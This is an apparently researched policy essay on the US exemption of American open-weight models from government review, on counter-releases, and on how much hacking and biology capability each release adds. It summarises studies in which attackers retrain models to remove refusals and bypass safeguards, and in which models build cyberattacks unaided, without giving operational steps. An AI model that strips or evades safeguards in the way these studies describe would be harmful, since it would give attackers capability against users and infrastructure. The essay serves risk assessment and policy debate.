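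On 4 August, White House officials showed the finished framework to the leading AI companies. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability need testing, and open models by American companies are exempt, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Three people gave Politico a similar account, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models in general.

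Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) noted that the government had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact wording is unknown. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. The exemption may also be temporary. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), officials may test open models later if those models make a leap in capability.

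The exemption gives American open models an advantage over closed American models, but not over Qwen or Kimi, because the framework does not cover Chinese models. Some people told Fortune that it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Nvidia or the start-up Reflection AI could publish its best model without waiting for a government review or risking a request to delay the release.

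The exemption is almost useless for a counter-release. A leading company's free model is by definition weaker than its best paid one, so it would rarely be state of the art in hacking or anything else. Even Kimi K3 might not have qualified, since British and American government testers found its hacking abilities significantly below those of the leading models. The exemption would influence only a company willing to publish a model close to its best, and neither OpenAI nor Google has shown any sign of that.

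### The case for testing open models too

The exemption pleased companies that wanted open models left alone, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Sacks has long warned that heavy regulation would favour the largest laboratories, which can best afford to comply with it. A review that takes OpenAI's lawyers a week could take a forty-person start-up a month, and the start-up has fewer other products to sell while it waits.

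A Just Security contributor argues that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before developers can sell or offer it in the United States. China already makes developers submit models for approval before public release, though it mainly checks their political content. The contributor says that calling Chinese open models too risky while exempting American ones uses safety as an excuse for protectionism.

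Anthropic, too, has called for testing all sufficiently capable models, and it opposes a blanket ban on open weights. It also wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, doubts that anyone can keep increasingly capable open models under control, because a developer can't recall or update weights after release. Anthropic publishes no open models, so universal testing would add to its competitors' obligations and leave its own about the same. Neither that advantage nor Nvidia's interest in selling chips makes either company's argument wrong.

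*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) recommends a course between ignoring Chinese models and banning them. The US would build up evidence about the risks and act directly against Chinese developers, which, according to the paper, depend on smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. It cites five government reports on Chinese open models. In one, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

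That difference matters for ordinary users and careless criminals, but less for determined criminals, who can train the refusals out of an American open model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the more constructive proposal that the United States should make developing safer open models a national priority. This would require money, which the government has mostly not provided.

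The disagreement depends largely on how capable open models become. As long as they trail the leading models in hacking, testing them would catch little and the exemption does little harm. If an open model reached the threshold, the government would have exempted from testing the kind of release it could do least about afterwards. Those who want universal testing want the system set up before that happens.

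### From August to December

Later policy documents barely reflect the turn towards American competitiveness. In August the White House published a national security technology strategy that lists 15 critical areas, including AI and twelve of its subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights. The strategy states that its lists are not comprehensive, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan.

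On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. The reported terms cover how a company runs itself and do not treat open weights differently from closed ones.

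The measure most likely to affect the competition was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, on remote access, in which Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for such chips. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

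Such a delay would help OpenAI and Google more than their own free models have, because a year-old Kimi model would put much less pressure on their prices than a recent one. American open models would also look better by comparison without improving. But as with a ban, if Chinese labs slow down, OpenAI and Google have less need to release open models in response.

### Whether policy has caused a counter-release

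The Action Plan can't explain gpt-oss, because Altman announced the model in March 2025, almost four months before the White House published the plan. OpenAI could have foreseen the plan's endorsement of open models, since the White House had asked for suggestions in February and the company sent some in March. But DeepSeek R1 is enough to explain the timing. OpenAI wrote that the release fitted the plan, but any company with business in Washington would have reason to say so, whether or not the plan had influenced it.

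Google's record also suggests that the plan had little effect. The company released three generations of Gemma before the plan and one after it, at about the same pace. It dropped its restrictive licence in the generation after the plan, but the plan contains no advice on licences, and competition from permissively licensed Chinese models explains the change better.

In the four months since the exemption, neither company has released a general-purpose open model larger than those it already had. That is a short time, but OpenAI took only about as long to go from announcing gpt-oss to releasing it. If either company had been holding back a large open model for fear of government review, it would have had time to publish one by December.

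Policy could still affect a later release, and the most direct evidence would be private messages like those OpenAI's leaders exchanged in 2022. An executive might write that the company should publish because of the exemption, or to win a federal contract. Without such messages, the circumstances of a release might show the influence of policy. Policy would be an obvious reason if a company needed government approval for a closed model and published the weights instead, or if it published a model soon after an agency offered to buy services built on American open weights.

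Officials presented the exemption 19 days after Moonshot launched K3, so a large American open model this winter could be a response to either. Comparing American companies with Mistral and Cohere might help separate the two causes. Both companies compete with the same Chinese models, but Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, and American policy does much less for them. If American companies began to publish more or larger open models and Mistral and Cohere did not, policy would be a more likely cause, though with so few companies the evidence would be only suggestive.

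## What counter-releases add to the spread of capability

A company that publishes a model to win developers back from Alibaba's Qwen also makes some AI capability easier to obtain, including for criminals and hostile states. How much easier depends on what people could already download. If Alibaba has published a better model, a weaker one from OpenAI adds almost nothing.

### Marginal diffusion

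Marginal diffusion is the spread of capability that a release causes beyond what other available models already allowed. Measuring it in a given skill, such as biology or hacking, takes two numbers. One is the margin, meaning how far the new model exceeds the best open-weight model already available:

$$M_k(r) = s_k(r) - \max_{m \in O(r)} s_k(m)$$

Here *s*ₖ is a model's score on a test of skill *k*, *r* is the new release, and *O(r)* is the set of open-weight models published before it. The other number is the time until another open-weight model outscores *r*.

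Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test. In March a company publishes one that scores 64, and in May another developer publishes one that scores 65. The March release raises the best open-model score by four points for two months. After May it adds nothing for hackers, though it might still be the best open model for chemistry.

The general comparison is easy for gpt-oss. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, and gives an uncertainty range for each score.

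| Open-weight model | Release date | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (updated) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |

Qwen3 had been online for 11 days when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and it scored 5.0 points higher than gpt-oss. The ranges of their scores overlap, so the two may have been about equally capable. But gpt-oss is very unlikely to have had a large lead, because even DeepSeek's model from May scored slightly higher than it did.

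The margin also depends on the user's machine. Qwen3's 235 billion parameters would need about 125 gigabytes if compressed as heavily as gpt-oss, too much for one 80-gigabyte chip. For people with a single chip, gpt-oss-120b had a positive margin at launch. By spring 2026, two models of about the same size, Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron 3 Super, had passed it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open models often report how frequently their models refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures cover only the released version, which attackers can retrain. Because they work at OpenAI, they could make the harmful versions themselves before gpt-oss launched.

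OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI has kept all of these versions private. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models: the May update of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

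Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would be below it too.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the others. It did well on written questions but less well at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In one test of that skill, 12 scientists with doctorates answered questions about 52 procedures, and no model reached 36.4%, the cutoff for the top fifth of the scientists.

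The retrained model's margin over the open models was small. It was about level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of R1 on another and indistinguishable from all three Chinese models on a third. It was clearly better than all of them only on the test with the 52 procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the retrained model similar to o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search.

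Retraining gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. According to OpenAI, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. In five simulated computer networks, neither model completed a single attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts could deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Most failures had little to do with hacking; for example, the model abandoned good ideas too early or wasted time on slow commands.

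The study also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's precautions, which was to roughly halve some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data. o4-mini, trained without that cut, did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. The comparison doesn't test OpenAI's separate filter for the most hazardous documents.

### How far to trust the comparison

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models for harm and tested most of them without web search. An attacker could retrain them and add web search, so gpt-oss's true margin over them was probably smaller than measured.

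Other limitations could have hidden some risk. The training data for hacking was small, it contained no attacks on real, previously unknown flaws, and the tools were basic. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and retrain, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so a small criminal group would probably find gpt-oss much easier to work with.

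Three outside reviewers, the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, sent OpenAI 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent.

Timing also affected the result. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out in July, during the review. When OpenAI added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out in biology because other open models had advanced so far. gpt-oss itself had not become safer, and if OpenAI had released it in July as planned, its lead over other open models would have been larger.

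Nobody can say exactly how long the remaining margin in biology lasted, because several of OpenAI's tests are private. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about five points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's general index in November 2025. If biology follows general ability, the margin disappeared within about three months.

### When every margin is small

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk from gpt-oss to be small, and OpenAI relied partly on their results when it decided to publish. The argument for comparing a model with those already available is strong, because nobody can take Qwen3 or Kimi K2 off the internet. Keeping an equally capable model private would withhold it from researchers and companies without depriving criminals of that capability.

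But every developer can argue that its own release adds little. Suppose open models become dangerous at a capability score of 150 and the best one now scores 140. Five developers publish in turn, each beating the previous best by two points. Each can truthfully make this argument, yet the fifth release reaches 150. Nobody can recall the weights, so the level never falls between releases.

The general ability of the best open models has risen in fairly small steps since gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's index, the top open model scored 145.8 in July 2025 (Qwen3), 146.5 in December (DeepSeek V3.2), 148.2 in January 2026 (Kimi K2.5) and 151.6 in April (Kimi K2.6). Each model's range of uncertainty overlaps with that of the one before, so any of the developers could have called its own advance marginal. Over those nine months, though, the best open model went from slightly below o3 to slightly above GPT-5.

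Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases pushes open models to dangerous levels without a single big jump. OpenAI did so by also requiring gpt-oss to stay below the High threshold after harmful retraining. A fixed limit solves the problem for the company that adopts it, because the limit doesn't move when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

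OpenAI's limit binds only OpenAI. If companies judged a release only by what it adds to the capabilities already available, the least careful developer would decide what everyone else could publish. For example, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete attacks without human help. The paper comes from Anthropic, whose closed Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in April. If only added capability counted, OpenAI could now publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. The US government's testing scheme would not stop the release either, because American open models are exempt.

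Competition for users also encourages positive margins. In the earlier worked example, a leader has to beat a rival's free model, not just match it, to win all of the free users. The release then adds that extra quality to the capability anyone can download. So far, the leaders' free models have not gone that far because the leaders want to protect paid sales.

### How far open models trail closed ones

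The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes the lag as preparation time for defenders of computer systems. A defender with access to a new closed model can find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model.

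Epoch AI has published average lags for general ability, and one of its researchers, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag in hacking. The American government's testers did both for one model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent figure comes from the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

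| Published | Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The figures differ partly because the lag changes from day to day. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. An estimate made just after a strong open release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before it.

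The measured lag also depends on the test. AISI's shorter estimate comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The longer estimate comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. On one of them, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

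A model may also do better on published tests than on private ones, because its developer can train for tests it has seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Zhipu placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test.

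For these reasons, the table doesn't show that the lag in hacking shrank and then grew. AISI did find that the lag narrowed on its own tests, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3's results suggest that they could repeat it within months, at least for some kinds of attack.

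AISI calculated that running a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack. An attacker with little money may gain more from a cheap, slightly older model than from the latest, expensive one.

### Who sets the open frontier

The top open model in these measurements always came from a Chinese company. Qwen3 led when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and later leaders came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. GLM-5.3 led in hacking in October 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led overall in December.

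By this standard, American counter-releases have not advanced the open frontier in general ability. gpt-oss was already behind Qwen3 when it was released. Gemma 2, released in June 2024, scored 122.9 on an earlier version of Epoch AI's index, below the 125.5 of Alibaba's Qwen2, which came out earlier that month. Google's later open models have been too small to lead.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, isn't a counter-release. Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026, and Raschka found it 175 days behind the closed models, which put it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's cloud business sells the computing that free models run on, as well as other companies' models, including OpenAI's, so Ergo has more in common with Nvidia's Nemotron than with gpt-oss.

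gpt-oss lagged by about as much as Ergo did. OpenAI's own o3-mini, released six months earlier in January 2025, scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index. Qwen3 came out only 100 days after o3 passed its level. So each year's best free American model trailed by about six months, while its Chinese rival trailed by about three.

A counter-release that ran only on large servers would have to beat Kimi to add much capability, but one that runs on small machines can make a capability available to people who previously couldn't run a model that had it.

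### Indirect routes

A release can also spread capability by helping other developers build better models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3. Anyone can read gpt-oss's full chain of thought, so competitors can see how a model trained this way works through a problem, how long it takes and when it checks itself.

The release of gpt-oss probably did not help Chinese laboratories much. DeepSeek had published R1, with its full reasoning, more than six months earlier, and the architecture of gpt-oss contained no secret techniques. Less experienced developers could still learn from how OpenAI combined compression with further training.

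Distillation is a more direct way to copy ability. The gpt-oss licence allows anyone to train on the model's outputs, and OpenAI cannot block people who run it on their own machines. But a model is a useful teacher only if it is better than its student at something. In August 2025 gpt-oss was more useful to makers of small specialised models than to Alibaba. Nobody seems to have documented a major competitor training on its outputs. A company willing to break the rules would gain more by distilling a stronger closed model, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing.

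The strongest indirect effect is probably on the hardware needed to run capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. gpt-oss-20b and the smallest Gemma 4 models reach many people who could not run a trillion-parameter Kimi model.

Misuse is harder to detect when people run models privately. A company that hosts Kimi K3 can monitor requests and close accounts, but nobody can monitor someone running gpt-oss or Gemma at home. These smaller models are much less dangerous today, but Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold. Once they do, a counter-release small enough to run at home could add more risk than a far stronger model that only data centres can run.

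However, American companies are not the main source of small models, so even here a counter-release adds capability only if it beats the Qwen model of the same size. Gemma 4 31B had no clear lead over its Qwen counterpart.

A counter-release might also provoke a stronger release from a rival instead of deterring it. DeepSeek released V3.1 about two weeks after gpt-oss, too soon to have trained a new model in response. Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a sudden effort afterwards either. The highest score for an open model rose by less than one point between Qwen3 in July 2025 and DeepSeek V3.2 in December. It rose faster in 2026, but by then gpt-oss was well behind, and Moonshot and Zhipu were competing with each other as well as with the American companies.

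### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei objects to open weights because a developer can't recall or update them. This objection matters most when someone discovers a danger after the release. The developer of a closed model could add a filter the same day. AISI agrees that a dangerous open-weight release creates a permanent risk, although it also uses open weights in its own safety research.

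A company that keeps a model private can still publish it later if it proves harmless, having lost only some time, but it can't undo a release if the model proves harmful. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, and it holds even if today's open models aren't dangerous.

Safeguards in the released model offer little protection in the meantime. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells the Claude models, so it benefits from the comparison. But CAISI, which sells no models, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused to help build an attack in ten test tasks, though it refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose.

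Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need them, as Hugging Face did during the July 2026 break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Suppliers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model from defenders in the middle of an emergency.

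Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, thinks Delangue overstates this. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Even if both download the same model on the same day, the hospital still has to test a fix, schedule the work and install it on machines that patients depend on.

Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote that publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less "fine", since GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and little seemed to have changed after its release. A wave of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he mostly kept to his view but doubted that "fine" was the right word and admitted that he was nervous. He still expects open models to speed up an existing trend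 rather than start a new kind of danger.

October 2026 is weak evidence for either side. Many of the discoveries came from people who were trying to fix the software, and closed models find vulnerabilities too, so it is hard to tell how much of the wave open models caused. An attacker who has found a flaw must also, for example, get a victim to a prepared website and then make use of what is stolen. But two months is a short time to judge a model that will stay available permanently.

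The defenders' argument supports strong open models in general, but it gives only limited support to the ones OpenAI and Google have published. Hugging Face could have used gpt-oss but chose a better Chinese model. An equally good American model would mostly have helped companies that refuse to run Chinese models or aren't allowed to. A defender can gain from a release only if it offers something existing open models don't, and the same is usually true of an attacker.

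Anthropic responded by offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to give defenders a head start. By Anthropic's count, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. This approach protects the software they examine, but Anthropic has to choose them, and a small hospital is unlikely to be chosen.

A leading company could combine the two approaches by giving selected defenders its model first and publishing the weights once a rival's open model was equally capable. At the current lag, it would have to wait roughly three to seven months. By then the release would add little for attackers, while defenders would gain an American model they could run themselves. The later release would also win fewer users, so a company that mainly wanted to draw developers away from Qwen would have little reason to wait.

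The head start helps only if people install the fixes in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received them. For software like Firefox, delivering fixes sooner after publishing them may protect users more than withholding one more open model.
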